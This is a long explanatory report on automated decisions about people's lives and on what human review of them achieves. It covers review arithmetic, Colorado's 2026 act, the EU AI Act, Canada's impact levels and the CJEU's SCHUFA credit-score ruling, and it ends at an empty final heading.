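# AI decisions about human lives with people only reviewing the outcome

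## What counts as a decision about a human life, and what reviewing the outcome means

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to reach a conclusion about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or how much benefit to pay. Some of these systems apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance. Others calculate a statistical score from past records, and the newest are AI models that can read a whole file and answer in prose. A failure of one kind does not show that another would fail, so it matters which kind a given case involved. Lawmakers tend to respond to worries about all of them by requiring a human check. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, observe that every regulatory regime relies on this safeguard, and ask what must be true of the human for the safeguard to be real. The answer depends on both the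 decision and the check, and people describe both loosely.

### Three readings of the phrase

In the narrow sense, a decision about a human life is one that may determine whether someone lives or dies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The aircraft had software called MCAS that adjusted its stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with little training on MCAS struggled to override it, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. People's lives depended on the software's commands, even though it followed fixed rules and had little in common with a current AI model.

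The middle reading covers decisions about health, liberty and legal rights. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a typical example in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026): a system that works out whether someone is entitled to a social security benefit, and how much. A refusal isn't immediately fatal, but it may leave the person unable to pay rent. This reading overlaps with what some laws call a consequential decision, meaning one that materially changes a person's health, liberty, income, family, or access to work, housing or services. Each law, including Colorado's, has its own list of what counts.

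The broad reading covers any choice that affects a person, such as a video service recommending the next film to a viewer. The ICO counts this recommendation as a decision made by a machine alone, but says the effect on the viewer is typically too slight for the legal protections to apply.

Most of the dispute concerns decisions covered by the middle reading. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve film recommendations, and a rule limited to life-and-death decisions would exclude those about benefits and bail. However, how a decision is classified also depends on the person it affects. A refusal to pay for treatment is formally a financial decision, but it may be fatal for the patient. Similarly, the ICO thinks that a game which profiles children to keep them playing probably has a significant effect on them, even though the data it uses is no more serious than the video service's.

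Regulators also differ somewhat on what counts as a "decision". The ICO considers a shop's payment system that rejects a certain type of card to be only applying a choice a human already made, but a lettings platform that weighs up a tenant's history and refuses the lease to be making a decision. The EDPS includes systems that run on predefined rules. The wider usage is more helpful here because a fixed rule can take away someone's income as completely as a learned model can.

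### What separates one case from another

Regulators have worked out severity and reversibility in the most detail. Canada's federal government sorts automated systems into four impact levels. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, effects at Level I are "reversible and brief", and at Level IV "irreversible and perpetual". Systems at the two lower levels may decide without a person, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

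The levels are a rougher guide to severity than they look, because they mix what happens to the person with how the department built the system. Officials determine the level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, whose risk questions carry at most 169 points. Questions about the impact on people account for 52 of those, and questions about data for 55. A system that scored all 52 impact points and none elsewhere would therefore score 31%, which is Level II, where no human has to be involved. A real system with that much impact would surely score points elsewhere too.

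The EU's AI Act is stricter about reversibility. Article 7, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out criteria for adding uses to the Act's high-risk list. Under these criteria, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. That seems right, because an office can easily restore a benefit but not the flat that the claimant lost in the meantime.

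The time available limits how thoroughly a person can check a decision. A benefits office can hold a refusal for a week while somebody reads the file, but the pilots of a 737 MAX did not have that long. The number of people affected also matters, because a machine repeats its mistakes, while one examiner with odd standards harms only a roomful of candidates. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades with an algorithm in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS.

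Finally, not everyone can contest the result. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists what UK law now requires for significant decisions that a machine makes alone: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. These rights do little for people who never learn that a machine made the decision, or who cannot wait for a response.

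### Who decides, and when a person looks

Suppose a system concludes that a claimant should lose her housing benefit. There are several ways to divide the work between the system and an officer:

- **Advice.** The system gives the officer a score or a recommendation, and the officer makes the decision.
- **Approval before effect.** The system decides, but the payment continues until the officer signs.
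- **Review after effect.** The payment stops first and the officer looks later. The officer may look at every case, at a sample, or only at the cases where a claimant complains.
- **Review of the record.** Nobody reopens the claimant's case. An analyst studies totals, such as how many claims the system refused last quarter and how many refusals fell on appeal.

An agency could adopt any arrangement in the last three entries and truthfully say that a human reviews the outcome, but the three affect the claimant very differently. Under approval before effect, her rent stays paid while the officer considers the decision. Under review on complaint, she has to notice the mistake, understand it and write in, all while receiving no money. Under review of the record, she may get nothing, even if the analyst spots the fault and has it fixed for next year's claimants.

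UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Under the ICO's draft guidance, someone with the training and authority to change the decision must be involved in each case before the organisation applies it. Spot checks do not qualify, and neither does human review that a bank provides only when a customer objects to an algorithm's decision to raise or refuse a credit limit. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

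Agencies review a sample of decisions when there are too many files for anyone to read them all. The EDPS points out that sampling is retrospective by nature, so the harm may already have happened. No one checks the decisions about people outside the sample, which is worse if the system performs badly for a group that the sample happens to miss.

Darapaneni and colleagues use terms common among engineers. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews totals. They say that people in the loop typically fail by rubber-stamping decisions when the queue is long, people on the loop by losing attention, and people over the loop by discovering harm to individuals late because they see only totals. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, they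 consider it impossible for a person to approve every action and propose requiring approval for certain classes of action instead.

Advice from a system can turn into automated decision-making, even though this arrangement looks the safest because a human decides. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, adopted a tool called HART that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. The EDPS reports that officers kept the final say on custody but frequently followed the tool. It recommends that organisations treat a system as though it were deciding alone if operators rely heavily on its suggestions. Canada's rules avoid this problem by covering systems that decide alone and, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, those that only assist an officer.

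### What human oversight is supposed to do

The EDPS defines human oversight as "the active involvement of at least one human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It calls oversight *meaningful* when the involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and *effective* when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Both definitions depend on results, while the ICO's test is based mostly on conditions such as timing, training and authority. A reviewer could meet all of those conditions without improving decisions or outcomes, and so not provide meaningful or effective oversight as the EDPS defines it.

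Most of the EDPS paper covers twelve assumptions that it considers false. Two are about the technology: that the system will face only the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand over to a human when it encounters something strange. Seven are about people and machines together, including that a machine's suggestion doesn't affect human judgment, that operators have the authority and tools to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The last three are that operators know what to do, can do it, and have intentions that fit the job.

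Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, contributes to several of these. It can come from trusting the machine or from feeling unqualified to disagree with it. But a reviewer may also have sensible reasons to defer. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. An adviser who accepted the algorithm's category was not necessarily biased towards machines, and better training would not have stopped managers from restricting overrides.

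### The arithmetic of review

How often a reviewer agrees with the machine is a poor measure of how well they review its decisions. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, and the EDPS reasonably asks how independent their judgment was. But a perfect reviewer of a machine that errs 5% of the time would also agree with it in 95% of cases. Judging the review requires two other numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The *wrong-reversal rate* is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

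Call the machine's error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and the wrong-reversal rate *f*. Review removes a share *e* × *c* of all decisions from the pile of errors and adds a share (1 − *e*) × *f* to it. So review lowers the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Take 10,000 decisions, a machine that errs in 4% of them, and a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the right decisions. The machine makes 400 errors. The reviewer corrects 120, which leaves 280, but also spoils 192 of the 9,600 right decisions. The total is now 472, and the agency would have made fewer mistakes by leaving the machine alone. The same reviewer does useful work on a worse machine:

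| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |
| 4% | 400 | 120 | 192 | 472 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |

The break-even error rate is *f* / (*c* + *f*), here 6.25%, where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the wrong-reversal rate. Even a small wrong-reversal rate does a lot of harm because it applies to the correct decisions, which far outnumber the wrong ones that reviewers could catch. A reviewer who signs everything catches no errors and reverses no correct decisions, so all 400 errors remain while everyone believes that somebody checked.

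Real wrong-reversal rates can be far above 2%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) pooled ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI that was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person disagreed, and people then adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time. If people who already agreed with a right answer kept it, the final answer was wrong in about 18% of the cases the AI got right. A reviewer with that rate would have to correct about 60% of the AI's errors to be as accurate as the AI alone. These people were weighing advice against their own opinion rather than checking a finished decision, so the 18% is more a reason for caution than an estimate of how often reviewers wrongly reverse decisions.

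The catch rate is also likely to fall as the machine improves. Human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes, so a reviewer who catches 30% of errors when one decision in ten is wrong may well catch fewer when one in a hundred is wrong. If anything, the 1% row of the table overstates how well the reviewer does. To correct an error, the reviewer must also find the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI had low confidence, and those who rejected a wrong suggestion got the right answer only 28.9% of the time. This problem does not arise in a yes-or-no decision, because rejecting a wrong "no" gives the right "yes", but it does when the decision is an amount of money or the length of a prison sentence.

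An agency can measure how often its reviewers catch wrong decisions. Some X-ray screening systems project fictional threats onto the screen at unpredictable moments and tell operators which ones they missed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends this technique for maintaining attention. A benefits office could similarly add decisions it knows are wrong to its reviewers' queue. It could also add decisions it knows are right, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them.

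When reviewers check only some decisions, they catch and introduce proportionally fewer errors. If the office in the 10% row checked a random 5% of its decisions, the reviewer would catch 15 errors and introduce 9, for a net gain of 6 out of 1,000 errors. Sampling at that rate is worth doing only to learn about the system. If decisions are reviewed only on complaint and one wronged person in ten complains, a 30% catch rate falls to 3%.

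All of this assumes that every error is equally harmful, which is seldom true. The EDPS contrasts a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a scan reading that misses a breast cancer. When some errors are worse than others, review is worthwhile if it removes more harm than it adds. In the 4% example, the reviewer corrects 120 errors and creates 192, so review is still worthwhile if a corrected error is on average more than 1.6 times as harmful as a new one. An office can arrange for that by reviewing only refusals. Every reversal then favours the claimant, and the new mistakes are payments to people who did not qualify, which is usually less harmful than leaving someone who did qualify without money. In the 10% row, review reduces the number of errors but still does net harm if the new ones are more than about 1.7 times as harmful as those it removes.

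The sums also depend on there being a right answer. A tumour is either malignant or not, even if nobody knows which yet. But there may be no right answer to how long a criminal sentence should be, or whether a home is safe enough for a child. In those cases, the two rates depend on whose judgment is used as the standard.

### The two positions

Supporters of wide use argue that an AI system should decide wherever it decides at least as well as the people who would otherwise do it, however high the stakes. They would compare the system's record with the human record, and keep case-by-case review only where it reduces harm. UK law took a step in this direction on 5 February 2026, when a more permissive regime with safeguards replaced a general prohibition on significant machine-only decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

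The case for exceptional use is that a person should make the decisions that greatly affect someone's life, and a machine should make them only in special circumstances, such as an emergency in which no person could act in time. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the European Commission's 1992 statement of the idea behind this view, that data processing may help with a decision but "human judgment must have its place". On this view, a machine's lower error rate is not enough to justify letting it decide, because the person affected is entitled to a decision-maker who can hear them out and answer for the result.

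## Colorado's list of consequential decisions

A law that protects people from bad automated decisions has to specify which decisions it covers. Legislators can list subjects, such as jobs and housing, or grade decisions by how much harm they may do. Colorado has used a list twice. The first version, from 2024, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

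### Seven domains and a test of influence

The act calls a decision consequential if it concerns a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven domains:

- education
- employment
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- financial and lending services
- insurance
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits

A price or contract term also counts if it is likely to substantially restrict someone's access to one of these. The list roughly matches the middle reading of a decision about a human life, but leaves out liberty.

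The system must also "materially influence" the decision. Its output has to be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring people or recommending an answer. A system that only advises can meet this test, so a company can't avoid the act just by having an employee make the final decision. California's rules, which start on the same day, are much narrower. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they apply only if a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, pointed to California when it asked Colorado to raise its threshold.

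The act's reach depends heavily on what "trivial" means. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "de minimis". Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it was not a "substantial factor". Suppose a letting agent sees that a program has scored an applicant as high-risk, then phones two former landlords, hears that she left rent unpaid, and turns her down. Under Standard 1 the score is probably more than de minimis, because the agent looked at it before deciding and the decision matches it. Under Standard 2 the landlord could argue that the phone calls mattered far more. The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on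 the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

The draft still presumes material influence if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agrees with it. Crenshaw objects that this penalises accuracy, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same answer as the tool. That's true, but only the company knows what its employee read, so it seems fair to make the company produce the evidence. The larger problem is that if its evidence of independent review is accepted, the act no longer applies, and the applicant has no right under it to an explanation, a correction or a second look.

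### What the list leaves out

The act excludes advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation. It also excludes cybersecurity, controls on money laundering, fraud prevention, and "low-stakes or routine" decisions such as scheduling and sorting customer-service requests.

Most of these exclusions are easy to accept, but an accusation of fraud can cost someone their income. If a system flags a benefit claim as fraudulent and the agency stops paying, the wording allows the agency to argue that this was fraud prevention and the claimant to argue that she lost a public benefit.

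The act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. This exclusion is riskier now than it would have been with older software. A current AI model can condense a 200-page file into one page, and a caseworker who reads only that page may refuse a claim because of something the model omitted. The exclusion would probably still apply, because the model produced no score or recommendation.

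Health care and insurance are on the list, but much of both is exempt. Most of the act applies to organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, only when they make decisions about employment. These organisations include health insurers and most hospitals in Colorado. Medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees are exempt too. Other insurers count as compliant if an existing Colorado statute on insurers' use of algorithms applies to them. So the act will usually not help a patient whose health insurer refuses to pay for an operation.

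The list leaves out policing, bail, sentencing and war. The 2024 law covered legal services, but the legislature dropped them from the new list. The act's purpose helps explain these gaps, since it is part of Colorado's Consumer Protection Act and protects people who want something, such as a job, a loan or a flat. A tenant whom an algorithm charges a larger deposit may therefore have rights under the act, but a defendant kept in jail partly because of a statistical score has none.

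The entry for public benefits may cover less than it seems to, because the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes a private contractor more clearly than a welfare office.

### What a person gets after an adverse outcome

A landlord may let a system refuse an applicant without anyone looking at her file. Most of her rights start after the refusal. Before then, the landlord only has to give notice that it uses such a system, and a prominent public posting is enough.

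Within 30 days of the decision, the landlord must send her a plain-language description of it and of the system's role, and explain her rights. The landlord must also give her a simple way to find out the system's name, its developer, and the kinds of data it used. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a tenant who has to pay a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because a system put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to tell her the score and identify the data behind it. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough, and a company that cannot explain how its system influenced a decision would be in breach. Explaining this may be difficult with a current AI model, because the reasons it gives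 for an answer are not necessarily what produced it.

She can then ask to correct the data. If the system used an eviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, she can have the record fixed. The right does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", so to challenge the score itself she needs the other remedy, "meaningful human review". The act requires a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, who:

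- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in conducting the review
- "does not default to the system output"
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it

This is a demanding definition. Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained individual with the authority to override the decision. That description omits the primary evidence and the rule against defaulting. The rule is unusual because it concerns how the reviewer reaches a conclusion, whereas a company can document training and authority in advance. It is also hard to enforce, because the act doesn't require companies to measure how many wrong decisions their reviewers catch.

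The August draft went further by barring reviewers from using automated decision-making technology to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. This would prevent a company from using one automated system to approve another's decisions and calling that human review. It would also prevent reviewers from using an independent system that might catch errors they would miss when tired.

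The greatest weakness is the timing, because a person reviews the decision only after it has taken effect, and only on request. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that the August draft gave companies 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to complete the review. If a landlord takes the full 30 days to send the disclosure and 45 to review the refusal, the applicant waits 75 days, plus however long she takes to ask, and by then somebody else will probably be living in the flat. In another example from the draft, an employer uses a system to choose 10 of 87 job applicants for interview. Any of the other 77 might be able to get a review, but by then the employer may have filled the job.

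Companies must provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A business that refuses thousands of people a week can argue that it cannot afford to reopen their cases, even though a mistake in its system would affect the most people.

People cannot sue under the act if their rights under it are violated, although existing discrimination law still applies. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose that grace period. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

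### Why Colorado replaced its 2024 law

The 2024 law mainly addressed discrimination. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on the developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The new act omits that duty, as well as mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The old law also offered human review on appeal where technically feasible. Under the new standard, a company may decline a review because of the cost, even if it could easily arrange one.

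Businesses had criticised the breadth of the risk-management and assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*. Governor Polis convened a working group to address such concerns, and FPF, a privacy think tank, notes that the new act includes several of the group's recommendations. Pressure also came from outside the state. A federal executive order cited the 2024 law as an example of excessive state regulation, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law in April 2026. The National Law Review recounts that xAI and the attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and that it agreed on 27 April. The new act removed the discrimination duties central to the lawsuit, which made many of xAI's claims moot. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the case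 was still open in October.

Supporters present the new act as a compromise. Senator James Coleman, one of its sponsors, says in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that it protects consumers and "is reasonable for businesses to comply with". Consumer groups are less satisfied. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the draft rules a positive step but testified in October that many of them would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

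The new act gives individuals a clearer procedure but removes the duty to assess systems for problems that no individual could see. Suppose a system refuses qualified tenants from one neighbourhood twice as often as those from elsewhere. A refused applicant sees only her own file, and reviewers who each reopen one refusal may find a plausible reason for it and miss the pattern. An impact assessment covers the whole record and is more likely to reveal the pattern, although a company may not search thoroughly for problems in its own system.

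The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the public hearing on 26 October complained about the short time left to comply and about conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The October draft kept the January date, and the department said only that it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The act does not make its start conditional on finished rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way.

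### Europe's longer list

The EU's AI Act also works from a list. Its Annex III names the uses that count as high-risk, and it reaches into several areas that Colorado leaves alone:

| Decisions about | Colorado's act | Annex III of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | On the list | On the list |
| Education | On the list | On the list |
| Loans | On the list | Creditworthiness, except fraud detection |
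| Homes | On the list | No separate entry |
| Insurance | On the list, but many insurers count as compliant | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Health care | On the list, but most providers in the state are exempt | Eligibility for public care, emergency triage |
| Public benefits | On the list | On the list |
| Policing | Absent | On the list |
| Migration and asylum | Absent | On the list |
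| Courts | Absent | Systems that help judges establish facts or apply the law |
| War | Absent | Outside the whole Act |

The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Colorado's narrower act will start eleven months before that.

The EU's AI Act also handles human oversight differently. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. This protects everyone the system affects, including people who would never have asked for a review. But the article generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in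 camera footage, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate data protection rules limit significant decisions made by machines alone, and whether they apply depends on a decision's effect instead of a list of subjects.

European law has the same difficulty as Colorado's with systems that only assist in decisions. A system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A developer who wants to avoid the duties has a reason to describe the system as preparatory, just as a Colorado landlord has a reason to stress the phone calls.

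### Canada's grades

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has no list of domains, applies to administrative decisions by federal departments and requires a human to make the final decision only at the upper two of its four impact levels. That requirement starts at Level III, where the effects are difficult to reverse and ongoing; at Level II, they are likely to be reversible and short-term. A department also needs approval from its own head to run a Level III system, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to run a Level IV system.

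A graded rule like Canada's can cover uses that nobody thought of when writing it. If a department creates a new kind of permit and has a machine issue it, officials can assess the system without waiting for an amendment. Grading also matches the safeguard to the harm. Colorado applies the same procedure to a person who pays a larger deposit and a person who loses all her housing support, whereas Canada can let a machine decide the minor matter alone and require a person to decide the serious one.

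A list of decisions is easier for outsiders to use than an impact score. A rejected job applicant knows that the decision was about a job, but she cannot work out the system's score from a refusal letter. In Canada, the department that wants to use a system also answers the questionnaire that scores it, and can lower the result. If the department gets at least 80% of the points available for measures that reduce risk, the impact score is cut by 15%, so a system that scores 55% would fall from Level III to Level II. These measures may well make the system safer, but the department does not have to show that they catch as many errors as the person who is no longer required at Level II.

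The level is also assigned to the system rather than to each person affected. A system that usually causes short payment delays may deserve a low level and still leave one claimant unable to pay rent. A list doesn't solve this problem either, but a right to review can if it considers what happened to that claimant. Colorado's August draft contained such a provision. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it set out factors for deciding when review is commercially reasonable and included a presumption for the severe and irreversible denial of a basic need.

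## The SCHUFA credit score ruling and Europe's limits on machine-only decisions

Europe's data protection rules limit machine-only decisions that strongly affect a person. But many organisations buy a score from another company and have their own employee make the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on whether the score itself can count as the decision.

### A refused loan

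The case began when a lender turned down a loan applicant in Germany, whom the court papers call OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates consumers' creditworthiness for other businesses. SCHUFA uses an older statistical method. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), explains that the company puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the group did.

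OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors went into the score or how much each counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

She complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse in October 2018, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to, while the lender might have the duty but would lack the information. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

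### The general bar and its three exceptions

The answer depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal effect on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Ending someone's benefit has a legal effect because it changes what they are entitled to. As examples of decisions that similarly significantly affect people, the GDPR's preamble lists automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

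Article 22 is worded as an individual right, but the CJEU interprets it as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under any of these, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. Further restrictions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data.

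Article 22 writes the case for exceptional use into law, since it lets a machine decide alone only for specific reasons. But these reasons differ from the ones supporters of exceptional use usually give. No exception depends on whether a human could have acted in time, how serious the decision is, or how accurate the machine is. A parliament could authorise a machine to stop disability benefits, as long as the law included safeguards. Once an exception applies, Article 22 guarantees only a review after the decision has taken effect, and only for people who ask for it.

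Breaking the rule can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### Why the score was already a decision

The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The second condition was easily met because a machine alone had produced the score. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

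The ruling therefore makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee at the end. A bank employee may read the file and sign the refusal, but only after the decision that counts has been made. SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores lawfully. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law supplied one.

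This test is odd because it makes the legal status of SCHUFA's work depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another also looks at their payslips and refuses only 60. SCHUFA has done the same thing for both banks, but it has probably made an automated decision only for the first. The judgment doesn't set a threshold between the two cases. A credit agency could ask its customers to declare that they always weigh other evidence.

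The ruling treats heavy reliance on a score as evidence that the score affects people, and it would apply equally whether the score was excellent or terrible.

The same reasoning could cover many AI systems that only advise. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on what it meant for AI. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the commissioner pointed out that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, much as they use credit agencies. A hospital or employer that follows its system's ranking almost every time could be in the same position as the bank.

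### Britain permits what Europe restricts

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, as Erskine-Fox describes. The Information Commissioner's Office published draft guidance on them, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. The regulator calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards", as the legal blog Inside Privacy reports.

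Unlike an employer in the EU, a British employer can now let an automated system reject job applicants without showing that a contract, a statute or consent allows it. The employer still needs an ordinary legal ground for using personal data, but its own legitimate interests can be enough. It must also tell applicants about the decision and give them a way to challenge it. Britain keeps the older approach for sensitive data, and the law firm Slaughter and May describes those rules as more onerous.

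These rules apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement, so their reach depends largely on what the ICO accepts as meaningful. Its draft guidance requires someone with the training and authority to change the outcome to be involved in each case before the decision takes effect. The legal directory Chambers summarises the ICO's position as requiring "active and genuine" involvement. The draft also defines "decision" broadly, according to the law firm Wiggin. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (Freeths, *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*).

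Many employers appear to fall short of this standard. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the regulator spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. A recruiter could review 2,000 rejections in under six hours by spending ten seconds on each, but would probably read little except the score.

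The British approach has the advantage of giving organisations less reason to pretend that a human decides. Under Article 22 they have a strong reason, because the pretence can make a forbidden practice look lawful. In Britain the machine's decision is usually lawful anyway, and an employer that admits to using one only has to inform people and hear their objections. The disadvantage is that most of the protection now depends on people objecting.

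### Europe's plan to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have stated when machine-only decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) criticises the plan and describes it as a move away from the general ban. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) also objected that it would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities wanted the changes clarified so that they would be "meaningful and legally sound", according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

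The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. Their first compromise draft appeared to drop it, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the next draft kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions.

But the member states also reinterpreted the first exception, which covers decisions necessary for a contract. Under a May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026), the fact that a human could also decide "does not prevent" the organisation from leaving the decision to a machine. If "necessary" instead meant that only a machine could make the decision, a bank could hardly ever use the exception, because an employee can nearly always read a loan application. When several automated methods would work equally well, the organisation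 should choose the least intrusive, but the draft does not extend this comparison to human decisions.

This wording is in a recital, a passage of the preamble that guides how courts read the law. It would still make a large difference to loans, insurance and possibly jobs, all of which involve contracts. Europe would keep its prohibition, but businesses would have much more room to use the exception they need most. People would still have the right to human intervention afterwards, so in these areas the result would look a lot like the British system.

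None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* does not mention Article 22, and the agreed wording may differ from the May draft. The European Parliament must still settle its own position before final negotiations can start. The campaign group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments to the package's privacy rules in its *Ranking*. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, hopes that Parliament will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, according to Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*.

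### A human decision or a well-calibrated one

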